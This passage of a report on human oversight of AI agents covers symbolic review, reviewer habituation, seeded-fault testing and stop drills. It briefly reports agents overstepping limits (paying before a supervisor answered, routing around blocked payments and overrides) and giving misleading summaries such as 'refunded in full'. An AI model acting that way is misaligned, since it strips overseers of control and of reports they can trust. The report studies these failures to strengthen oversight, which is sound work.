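Most of these steps help only if the supervisor's decision can still change something. Suppose agent 117 had escalated its claim at 10:42, asking whether it could pay 540, and had then paid 495 and closed the claim without waiting for an answer. At 11:27 a supervisor reads the question and approves the payment. Her approval either has no effect or causes the system to pay the customer 540 on top of the 495, and in both cases the dashboard counts it as a prompt human decision.

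The delay can affect other claims too. If the agents work an eight-hour day, each decides about nine more claims in those 45 minutes, and the fleet decides about 1,900. If the question was how to interpret a new clause in the policy terms, the agents guessed at the answer for every similar claim they decided in that time.

The simplest remedy is to block the claim and let the agent keep working. Agent 117 puts the claim aside and takes the next one, unless the next one depends on the same question. Cheng and colleagues show this kind of pause in the log of an agent that writes group emails. After drafting a message, the agent asks for approval and waits. The person replies that the event date is wrong, and the agent writes a new draft before anyone has received the email.

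Waiting for the user wastes time, as the developers with idle agents found. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking the user about every small choice would be too burdensome, and suggest showing minor assumptions for review afterwards. The refund company could require agents to stop only when a wrong choice would do real harm. An agent unsure whether to address a customer as "Dr" can choose, record the choice and continue, but one unsure of the refund amount should stop before paying.

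Each escalation should therefore state the exact action, a deadline for replying, and what will happen if nobody replies. Before acting on the supervisor's answer, the system should check that the claim hasn't changed since she saw it. If it has, the question should go back to her with the new facts. The team can also count how many answers arrived after the agent had already acted. If this happened with 40 of the day's 200 escalations, the supervisors spent 160 minutes on decisions that could no longer prevent anything.

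## When human oversight becomes symbolic

Oversight is symbolic when it formally exists but doesn't change what the agents do. This happens, for example, when a supervisor answers after the agent has acted. Most other forms of symbolic oversight leave the dashboard looking normal, because supervisors still open cases and record decisions.

### Six conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if she can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation, is alert enough to decide and follow through, and wants to reduce the risk. A company checking its own arrangements may find it easier to use six conditions that are more concrete. The table shows how the refund company could stop meeting each one, and what its records would still show.

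| The supervisor... | How the company could lose this | What the records would still show |
|---|---|---|
| can see the relevant facts | The screen shows the agent's summary, "refunded in full", but not the 540 owed or the 495 paid | A reviewed and approved claim |
| has enough time | A storm brings 1,000 escalations, which leaves 86 seconds for each | An empty queue by evening |
| can judge the case | She joined after the agents took over and has never worked out a refund herself | A review by a trained supervisor |
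| has the authority to act | She can mark a payment as wrong, but only the developers can hold it, and they read her notes once a month | A verdict on every case |
| can act before the harm | The bank sends payments at 18:00, and she reads the day's cases the next morning | Every case reviewed within 24 hours |
| pays no penalty for acting | She must write a report whenever she overrules an agent, and her bonus depends on how many claims she closes | A low override rate, as if the agents rarely made mistakes |

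Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for missing another. A supervisor with an excellent dashboard but no authority can watch the agents but can't intervene. Small weaknesses also compound. If each of the six conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only 53%.

Authority means that the supervisor's decision takes effect. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give the example of a doctor who disputes a system's diagnosis. The system must let the doctor change it and then use the new diagnosis. Refusing an agent's request may not be enough to stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when denied permission. Agent 117 did this after its payment was blocked.

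A supervisor who audits agents can act before harm only in a looser sense, because audits review decisions the agents have already carried out. She is too late to protect the customer affected by a faulty decision, but her review still counts as oversight if it stops the same fault from affecting the next customer.

The penalty for acting may be small and therefore easy to overlook. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain a decision can make people more careful. But if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, they may stop overruling it. The refund company could avoid this by asking for the same short note whether a supervisor approves a decision or changes it.

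### Reviewers who approve more over time

Developers usually review an agent's code before adding it to a project, and on public projects these reviews leave a record. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used such records to test whether people grow less careful as they gain experience with agents. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten submissions from coding agents, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

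The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the 400 reviewers, 208 (52%) became more approving, 112 (28%) became less approving and 80 (20%) did not change. The typical reviewer made only 17 reviews, so chance could explain any one person's change. But if nothing had changed overall, about as many reviewers would have become less approving as more approving, and the difference between 208 and 112 is far too large to be chance.

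The reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something the more it recurs. Another possible explanation is that the agents got better, which would make it sensible to approve more of their code. The table shows how far the study's checks go.

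| Rival explanation | What Yu and colleagues found | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers became more lenient about everything | Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June | Better agents would produce the same contrast |
| The agents' submissions became easier to review | Their median size stayed the same | Code of the same length can be simpler or have fewer faults |
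| Only one agent improved | People who reviewed several agents became about nine points more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin alike | All three improved, since their makers updated them during 2025 |
| All the agents improved during the year | Approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date | Experience and date rise together, so a short history can barely separate them |

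The fall in comments doesn't prove that reviewers read less closely, because a reviewer can read closely without commenting, and better code leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. They have good evidence that repeat reviewers approve more and write less, but nobody knows whether those reviewers also miss more faults. Even in the last tenth of their experience, repeat reviewers approved only 42.4% of submissions.

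The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The delay includes all the time a submission spent waiting, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers inspected submissions more closely. If a refund agent escalates a claim at 5 p.m. and a supervisor approves it at 9 the next morning after a ten-second look, the delay is 16 hours.

### Silent defects and confident reviewers

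Researchers can plant faults and count how many of them people miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI tools about times they had accepted work without evaluating it. Some had done so deliberately because the task was unimportant. Others realized only afterwards that they had not evaluated the work, for example when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

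They then asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant got in checking.

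| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by other routes. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Judged by the number of tests or clicks, participants would have looked diligent in more than nine out of ten tasks.

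Time spent was a better sign of success than activity. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the ones they didn't. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time in successful tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the last figure, so it does little more than justify a larger study.

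More encouragingly, after participants completed the first three tasks and saw how their solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

The 39% figure depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants also said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But a third of their tasks contained a silent defect. A refund supervisor meets serious faults much less often, which probably makes them harder to catch.

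### Approval prompts that nobody reads

Some reviewers stop looking at individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which agents had destroyed, altered or leaked files, or could have done so. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not show what the action would do.

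An uninformative prompt can look harmless. If an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`, the user sees a routine command but approves whatever the script contains. A refund screen that asked "Approve claim 48213?" would be just as uninformative. A user who keeps the prompts on may have to answer hundreds in one session. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent prompts with too little information lead people to allow everything.

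The reports fit this explanation but don't prove it. Zhong and colleagues collected only cases that had gone wrong or exposed a weakness, so they can't say how many people allow everything without harm. A report of a lost file is also weak evidence of why its owner turned the prompts off. Faults in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and faults in the model to 168, so users were the least common of the three causes.

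*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) provides more direct evidence about motives, though from only 16 people. Thirteen of them said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. People who chose "Allow Once" every time were therefore not necessarily safer. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than from growing trust.

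A sensible supervisor may also find it easiest to approve requests without reading them. Suppose she handles refunds and receives 90 approval requests a day, which take six hours to read, and 97% of them are sound. If she approves them all unread, she lets through about three bad ones a day, and another department receives the complaints weeks later.

### Why attention and skill fade

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's answer instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely with reliable systems, because people have good reason to turn to other work. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. Seeing the system's answer first makes automation bias worse, since people tend to notice facts that support an answer they already have. A supervisor who reads "refund due: 495"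 before opening the policy is more likely to find a calculation that gives 495.

Attention also declines when little happens. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) draws on earlier research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch an uneventful source of information for more than about half an hour. The refund supervisors review cases for six hours a day. Reading cases probably holds their attention better than watching a dial would, but a long run of correct decisions is also uneventful.

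Rare faults are harder to catch, even for someone looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people could still distinguish rare targets from other objects but had become less willing to report them.

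Serious faults are much rarer in the refund company's random audit than in any of these experiments, at about one in 3,300 cases. The miss rates may differ because reading a claim is different from searching an image, but the more faults the supervisors overlook, the weaker a clean audit is as evidence.

When agents improve and faults become rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of the faults, but the harm can still fall because fewer get through in total. Based on figures from Wolfe and colleagues, reviewers checking 1,000 cases would miss 16 of 100 faults if 10% of cases were faulty, and three of 10 if 1% were.

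Skill fades more slowly. Bainbridge observed that people lose skills they don't practise, and that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, which later operators would not have done. The refund company has the same problem if its current supervisors used to decide claims themselves and their successors never will. Reviewing 90 cases a day gives the new supervisors some practice, but checking a figure on the screen takes less skill than working it out.

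Bainbridge also noticed a contradiction in automating a job because a machine does it better, then asking a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The refund supervisors can check the agent's work when they have information it lacked or more time for each case. If they read the same letter in less time, they have no obvious advantage over the agent.

### Does the design of agents weaken their overseers?

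In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi combine these findings into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing an agent requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that long use of automated systems erodes all three. In their view, current agents speed up the decline because users have to do their own task while supervising the agent, and because developers build the displays around the agent's processing instead of what a person needs to know.

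Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by whether users approve of the results. If tired overseers approve anything that reads fluently, training may favour confident accounts that are easy to skim. The next overseers would then have even less reason to look closely. The risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it in any working system.

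They answer three objections:

- People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is still running.
- Better explanations and logs may solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but an explanation can be wrong and still increase trust, and no interface prevents the fatigue of a long session.
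- Better training may make agents safe enough to need no oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers would reward the wrong behaviour.

A harder objection is that much of their evidence concerns people who hand their own work to AI, such as students writing essays, rather than people whose main job is to review, and some of it is self-reported. A supervisor who has enough time to work through difficult claims may maintain her judgement rather than lose it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants with more experience of agents fixed as many silent defects as less experienced participants, and people improved after seeing their results. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt their agent more often, which is weaker evidence for the same view.

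None of these studies followed full-time reviewers for years, so it is still unclear whether overseeing agents by itself wears people down. The case that bad design causes harm is stronger. When nearly all of a reviewer's job is approving correct decisions, they get little practice at finding faults and have little reason to expect any. Mitchell and colleagues don't regard the decline as inevitable, and recommend remedies such as rotating reviewers and having them do some of the work without AI.

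### Claim reviews at Cigna

An organisation can also set up a review that nobody could do well. In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of a large US health insurer. Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses the company would pay for. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed off on the denial.

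According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Those reviews took about 100 hours in total, and would have taken 20,000 hours at the refund company's four minutes a case. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

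Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple code-matching tool that used no artificial intelligence and was meant to pay doctors faster for common, low-cost tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care.

Cigna's defence is partly fair. PXDX was an old-fashioned sorting rule, far simpler than an AI agent, and an average of 1.2 seconds per case doesn't prove that the doctors read none of them. But a patient can still receive a bill for a test she has already had, and the defence doesn't explain the doctor's role. If matching two codes was enough to decide a claim, the doctor's signature added nothing, but if the claim needed medical judgement, 1.2 seconds was too short to exercise any.

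The case is useful for judging AI oversight because the doctors apparently met several of the conditions. They had medical training and, on paper, the authority to approve a claim. But they lacked time, and records showing that a doctor had approved every denial would not have revealed that.

### Rules that legitimise a faulty system

The usual response to a risky automated system is to require a person to oversee it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two problems. First, the policies rely on people being able to oversee the systems, although the evidence suggests that they often can't. Second, the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge without asking whether the system was good enough to use.

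Suppose the refund company's agents wrongly refuse 5% of claims. Directors might hesitate to introduce such a system if it had no supervisors. If they hear that "a human reviews difficult cases", they may agree to it, even if the supervisors see only 1.8% of decisions and almost none of the wrongful refusals, and so change few of the agents' decisions.

There are good replies to Green. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. In some tasks, people and machines together were more accurate than either alone. For example, a system that is unsure can offer a short list of likely answers and let a person choose. Imperfect reviewers can also be useful. If the refund supervisors find 14 of the 20 serious faults each day, removing them because they miss six would leave customers worse off.

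The European Union's AI Act requires more than a person's presence. People must be able to oversee high-risk systems *effectively*. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who only seems able to influence a system doesn't provide effective oversight. Requiring effective oversight is a reasonable answer to Green if somebody tests whether the oversight works. Otherwise, a company can satisfy an inspector with an organisation chart and a log of approvals.

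Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before the public reviews and approves the system. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. A private insurer has no equivalent public review, but its directors could ask for the same evidence. The refund company's directors could require supervisors to catch an agreed share of known faults in a trial before the agents start issuing refunds.

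### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her argument by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, a "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

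One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who failed to realise that a valve was stuck open. But a light on their control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not that it had closed. A refund supervisor could be in the same position if her screen showed a green tick for "refunded in full" based on the agent's report. If a customer complained, an investigator would find her name on the approval and might blame her.

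Elish studied a few well-known accidents, so her work doesn't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Some operators really are careless, and the quality of review might fall at a company that never held anyone responsible. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she could affect it, knew enough about it and was in control of her own actions. By that standard, a supervisor who had four minutes, the right figures and the power to hold the payment can fairly be held responsible for approving it, while one who had 86 seconds and a misleading tick is much less responsible.

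People's sense of responsibility is a poor guide to whether they had control. Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, of which an AI system left six, four, two or one available. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant chose.

In an experiment with volunteers and a simulated drone, none of the participants could have prevented the final crash. Those with only one available action felt less responsible for it than those with more, but they didn't hold the system's developer any more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Professional supervisors may react differently, but the experiment suggests that an organisation could make people feel responsible by giving them a choice that makes no difference.

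The refund company can protect its supervisors from unfair blame by recording what the screen showed at each approval, how many other cases were waiting and whether the payment had already gone out. An investigator could then tell whether the person who approved a wrong payment had a real chance to stop it.

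## Testing whether oversight still changes outcomes

A record of what each supervisor saw before approving a claim is useful after an accident, but it doesn't show whether their reviews make any difference day to day. Testing this requires auditing the supervisors' side of the system as well as the agents.

### Why approval rates prove little

Suppose each escalated claim arrives with the agent's proposed decision, and 2% of these proposals are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them, but so would someone who rejected 2% at random. Someone who approved everything unread would approve 100%. An approval rate above 95% alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors.

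Some monitoring products use approval rates in their warning rules. Nomotic's *Escalation Analytics Panel*, a help page for one such tool, says that "High approval rates (>95%) combined with fast review times may indicate rubber-stamping." Including review time makes this rule better than one based on approval rate alone. But the page doesn't specify what counts as a fast review, and a routine claim may need only 40 seconds.

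Nomotic also wants reviewers to change the automated decision in 20–40% of escalations, and treats a rate below 10% as a sign of too many escalations. The page gives no data to support either threshold. If 2% of proposals are wrong, even perfect reviewers will fall far short of the target, but their work may still be worthwhile. For the refund company, a review costs 3 and has a 2% chance of saving 300, which is worth 6 on average.

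Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more agent code as they gained experience, and they suggest a second inspection whenever one reviewer approves a long run of cases. The length of a suspicious run depends on how often the agents are wrong. If 2% of the agents' proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer who handles 1,000 claims a month will approve at least 150 in a row about once a month. Such a run is a good reason to reread some of the claims, but not to accuse anyone.

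### Better measures of review

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging human approval by several kinds of evidence together, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen showed what the action would affect. The table adapts some of the paper's measures to the refund company and adds two others.

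| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relative review time | Time spent on a case ÷ usual time for that type of case | An open screen doesn't prove that anyone was reading |
| Changes by case type | Proposals edited or rejected ÷ proposals reviewed, for each type | Some changes make a correct decision wrong |
| Agreement on faults | Cases both reviewers rejected ÷ cases either rejected | Both may miss the same faults |
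| Time to competent control | Minutes from handover to the first sound action | A lucky guess looks like competence |
| Effective interventions | Interventions that altered the result ÷ all interventions | An altered result may be worse |

Review time means little until the team compares it with the difficulty of the case. Suppose two supervisors each review 30 routine claims and 20 disputed ones in 200 minutes. The first spends the team's usual two minutes on each routine claim and seven on each disputed one, while the second spends four minutes on every claim. Both average four minutes per claim, but the second supervisor gives disputed claims little more than half the usual time. She may know the policy terms well, so the next step is to reread some of her disputed claims.

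A supervisor's rejection rate also needs to be compared with the share of proposals that are wrong. If careful rereading shows that 5% of the proposals on disputed claims are wrong, and she rejects only 1% of the proposals on those claims, she lets through at least four out of five faulty ones. This would be hard to see in her rejection rate across all claims if most of them were routine.

Measuring agreement requires a second reviewer to decide some of the same claims without seeing the first verdict. A legal commentary published by Mondaq recommends drawing random samples outside the normal queue, so that reviewers can't predict which cases will get extra scrutiny. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 500 claims. Each rejects ten, including six that both reject. They agree on 98.4% of all claims, but on only six of the 14 that at least one of them rejected.

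The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults there were:

estimated faults = first reviewer's rejections × second reviewer's rejections ÷ rejections in common

The estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 17 faults. Each supervisor probably caught about 60% of them, and about three escaped them both. The estimate assumes that every rejection was right and that the two supervisors miss faults independently. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which one searcher tended to miss the same targets as the other. If supervisors behave the same way, more than three faults escaped.

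Time to competent control matters when a person takes over from an agent. Hsu and colleagues separate it from the time to acknowledge the handover, because a person can click "accept" long before understanding the problem. They would also record what information the person received and what the agent did during the delay. In the earlier underpayment example, the supervisor acknowledged the alert within seconds but needed another 16 minutes before she knew to hold the payments.

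Finally, the team should check what happened after each intervention. Suppose supervisors overrule 20 decisions in a week, but five were payments that had already left the bank, and agents found a way around three others. Only 12 interventions changed the outcome, and a second reviewer should check whether those changes were right.

### Seeded cases step by step

All these measures depend on knowing, or estimating, which real decisions were wrong. With seeded cases the company knows the answer beforehand, because it put the fault there. It could run such a test as follows:

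1. **Draw realistic faults.** Copy real claims whose correct outcome is certain, then add faults that agents have actually made, including some that reviewers first missed. Two experienced people should agree on the right answer before anyone uses the case.
2. **Block any real effect.** Register the test claims with the payment and letter systems so that approving one sends nothing to anybody. The reviewer's screen must not show the block. Try it on one case first, and leave test claims out of the fleet's indicators.
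3. **Set the frequency.** Five seeded cases a day would make up about 1.4% of the team's 360 reviews and take 20 minutes. A computer should choose the time, the queue and the supervisor at random.
4. **Record the reason as well as the verdict.** A supervisor who rejects a claim because of a spelling mistake hasn't caught the wrong payment.
5. **Give feedback.** Once the supervisor has submitted her decision, tell her that the case was a test and show her the fault.

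After ten working days, the company has results for 50 seeded cases.

| Fault | Seeded | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment differs from the amount owed | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Agent refused a valid claim | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Agent applied the wrong policy terms | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The supervisors caught 60% of the faults, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. This affects how many clean audits the company needs to show that the serious-fault rate is below 0.1%. It would need 3,000 if reviewers caught every fault, but it needs 5,000 if they catch 60% and about 6,500 if they catch 46%.

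The breakdown by type is more useful for deciding what to fix. The gap between 85% and 33% is too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that supervisors compare amounts well but rarely open the policy. Showing the relevant clause beside the agent's decision might help. Another 50 seeded cases could test the new screen, but they would reliably detect only a large improvement, because with 50 cases before and 50 after, chance could explain a change of almost 20 percentage points in the total.

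A supervisor who rejected every claim would catch all the seeded faults, so the company also has to count how often reviewers reject sound claims. The result probably overstates how well reviewers do without seeding, because people miss more faults when faults are rarer. Serious faults turn up about once in 3,300 cases in the random audit, while a seeded fault would turn up about once in 70, so the 60% may not hold if the seeding stops.

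The company can test more of the system by inserting some faults before the AI monitor instead of placing them directly in the review queue. If the monitor flags 14 of 20 such faults and supervisors catch nine of those 14, together they stop 45% of the faults.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for many years. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

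*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1.2 million threat image projections (TIP) shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compares the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. When a screener's TIP score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing were nearly 1.5 times as high, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

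This is good evidence that performance on planted threats predicts performance on real objects, though an earlier study found a correlation in one dataset and none in another. The scores overstated detection of real objects, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats. A refund supervisor who catches 60% of seeded faults may likewise catch less than 60% of real ones.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 projections per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. A standard formula, which fitted their data well, gives the number needed for any target:

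tests needed = tests so far × target × (1 − current reliability) ÷ (current reliability × (1 − target))

They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person. Each refund supervisor gets about 1.25 seeded cases a day, so reaching 214 cases would take about 171 working days. The airport figures don't give the exact number needed for refunds, but they show that a month of results is weak evidence about an individual. A supervisor who caught six of 12 faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from 25% to 75%.

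The number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years because most screeners came to detect nearly everything. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. They couldn't tell whether scores had risen because screeners became more skilled or because they had seen the images before.

### Does testing make reviewers better?

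TIP is also meant to keep screeners alert by making threats seem less rare, but the laboratory evidence that this works is mixed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and confirmed that people become less willing to report targets when targets are rare.

The shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every case, perhaps because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Most of these comparisons are between different experiments, and smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias. Even so, the refund company has reason to give feedback on the seeded cases and to avoid showing a green "correct" after each ordinary approval.

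Chen and Howe tested planted cases more directly. Volunteers searched images for a target that appeared in 4% of them, under two arrangements that required the same amount of work. Either two people read each image, or one person read each image plus extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share with a target to 44%. With the extra images, people found more targets but also reported more that weren't there, and the two experiments gave no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from images without one.

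More willingness to reject can still be useful, because a needless rejection at the refund company takes a few minutes and delays one payment, while an overpayment may never be recovered. But five seeded cases a day give reviewers far less exposure than Chen and Howe used.

In some studies, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made trained baggage screeners and cell-sample readers better at telling targets from harmless items. The effect fades within a few dozen cases. One of the earlier experiments used a burst of 40 cases, which would take a refund supervisor 160 minutes. For now, there is a much stronger argument for using seeding to measure reviewers than to improve them.

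### Reviewers who recognise the tests

A test stops working if reviewers can tell it from real work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. About a third looked unrealistic, because the projected item seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle, or because nobody would hide a weapon in that place. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

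Screeners who notice such flaws may start looking for them instead of for weapons. Round amounts, an unusual range of claim numbers or customers with no history could similarly reveal which refund claims are seeded. Before using a batch, the company can mix 25 seeded claims with 25 real ones and ask an experienced colleague from another team to tell them apart. She would get about 25 right by guessing, so if she gets 35 right, the seeded claims need to be more realistic.

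Screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection. Buser and colleagues give this as a reason to continue covert tests, which also cover hand searches and other tasks that TIP can't test.

### Fairness to the people being tested

Reviewers can know that tests happen without knowing which cases are tests. The screeners in the airport study knew that TIP monitored them, and Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the extra images because hospitals couldn't deceive radiologists. The refund company should announce the programme before it starts and agree with staff on who sees the results and what consequences they may have.

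Riz à Porta and colleagues report that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who score below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, because nobody has yet calibrated such tests for people who approve agents' actions.

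At the refund company, managers could see the whole team's results, and each supervisor could see her own. Every supervisor should get the same mix of difficulty, and each result should be shown with the number of cases waiting at the time. If supervisors catch 75% of faults when they have four minutes and 40% when they have two, the manager has to fix the workload. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later, so they can correct themselves. They also suggest rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of the agents' work.

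Paying supervisors for every fault they catch would be a mistake, because they would earn the most by rejecting anything doubtful, which would delay sound claims.

### Removing the review

A supervisor can pass every test and still add little if the agents' decisions are already good. The most direct check is to compare outcomes with and without her. The traces record both the agent's proposal and the final decision, so the company can do much of this comparison using the traces alone.

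Suppose supervisors review 2,000 escalated claims of between 500 and 600 and change 30 of the decisions. An independent reader checks those 30 and finds that 26 changes corrected a fault and four introduced one. The reviews removed a net 22 faults and cost 6,000, at 3 each. If a fault in this group costs 60 on average, the reviews saved 1,320, and the 133 hours they took would have been better spent reviewing refusals.

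This comparison assumes that removing the review would change nothing else, but it might. Developers may leave a known fault in place because they expect supervisors to catch it, and customers may complain because their claims wait for a person. A removal test checks for such effects. The company randomly exempts half of the claims in a low-risk group from review, then compares complaints, reversals and waiting times in the two halves. Somebody who doesn't know which half a claim came from should also audit a sample, since customers rarely report overpayments.

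If both halves contain few errors, the supervisors had little to catch. If both contain many, the review isn't working. But small differences are hard to detect. To reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, the auditors would have to read about 2,300 claims from each half, which would occupy the whole team for almost 13 days. The test is therefore worth running only when the answer would free a lot of review time.

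The company should limit the test to errors that are small and easy to correct, set a maximum loss in advance, and exclude any claim that the law requires a person to review. A good result for small payments would not justify ending the review of large ones.

### Stop drills

Supervisors may go months without having to stop an agent, so the company needs to practise doing it. A drill for the 60 agents on version 3.2 might go as follows.

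| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The drill leader reports that version 3.2 may be paying the wrong customers |
| 10:04 | The supervisor finds the right group and orders a pause |
| 10:05 | 57 agents have stopped |
| 10:12 | The last three agents stop |
| 18:00 | The bank sends the payments that the agents had already queued |

The 60 agents make about 12 decisions a minute, so the four minutes before the order matter more than the three slow agents. The worst fault is in the last row. In a real emergency, the supervisor would have thought she had stopped the payments when she had stopped only the agents. A second drill should check that the company can restart them without paying anyone twice.

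Drills also need to test judgement. Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised against stopping the test. Mondaq recommends a defined protocol for stopping when something looks even slightly wrong, with enough organisational backing that people expect such stops. Some drills should therefore begin with an ambiguous alert at lunchtime or on a weekend, when the most senior person is away. If the alert proves harmless, nobody should criticise the supervisor for stopping.

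### What EU law requires

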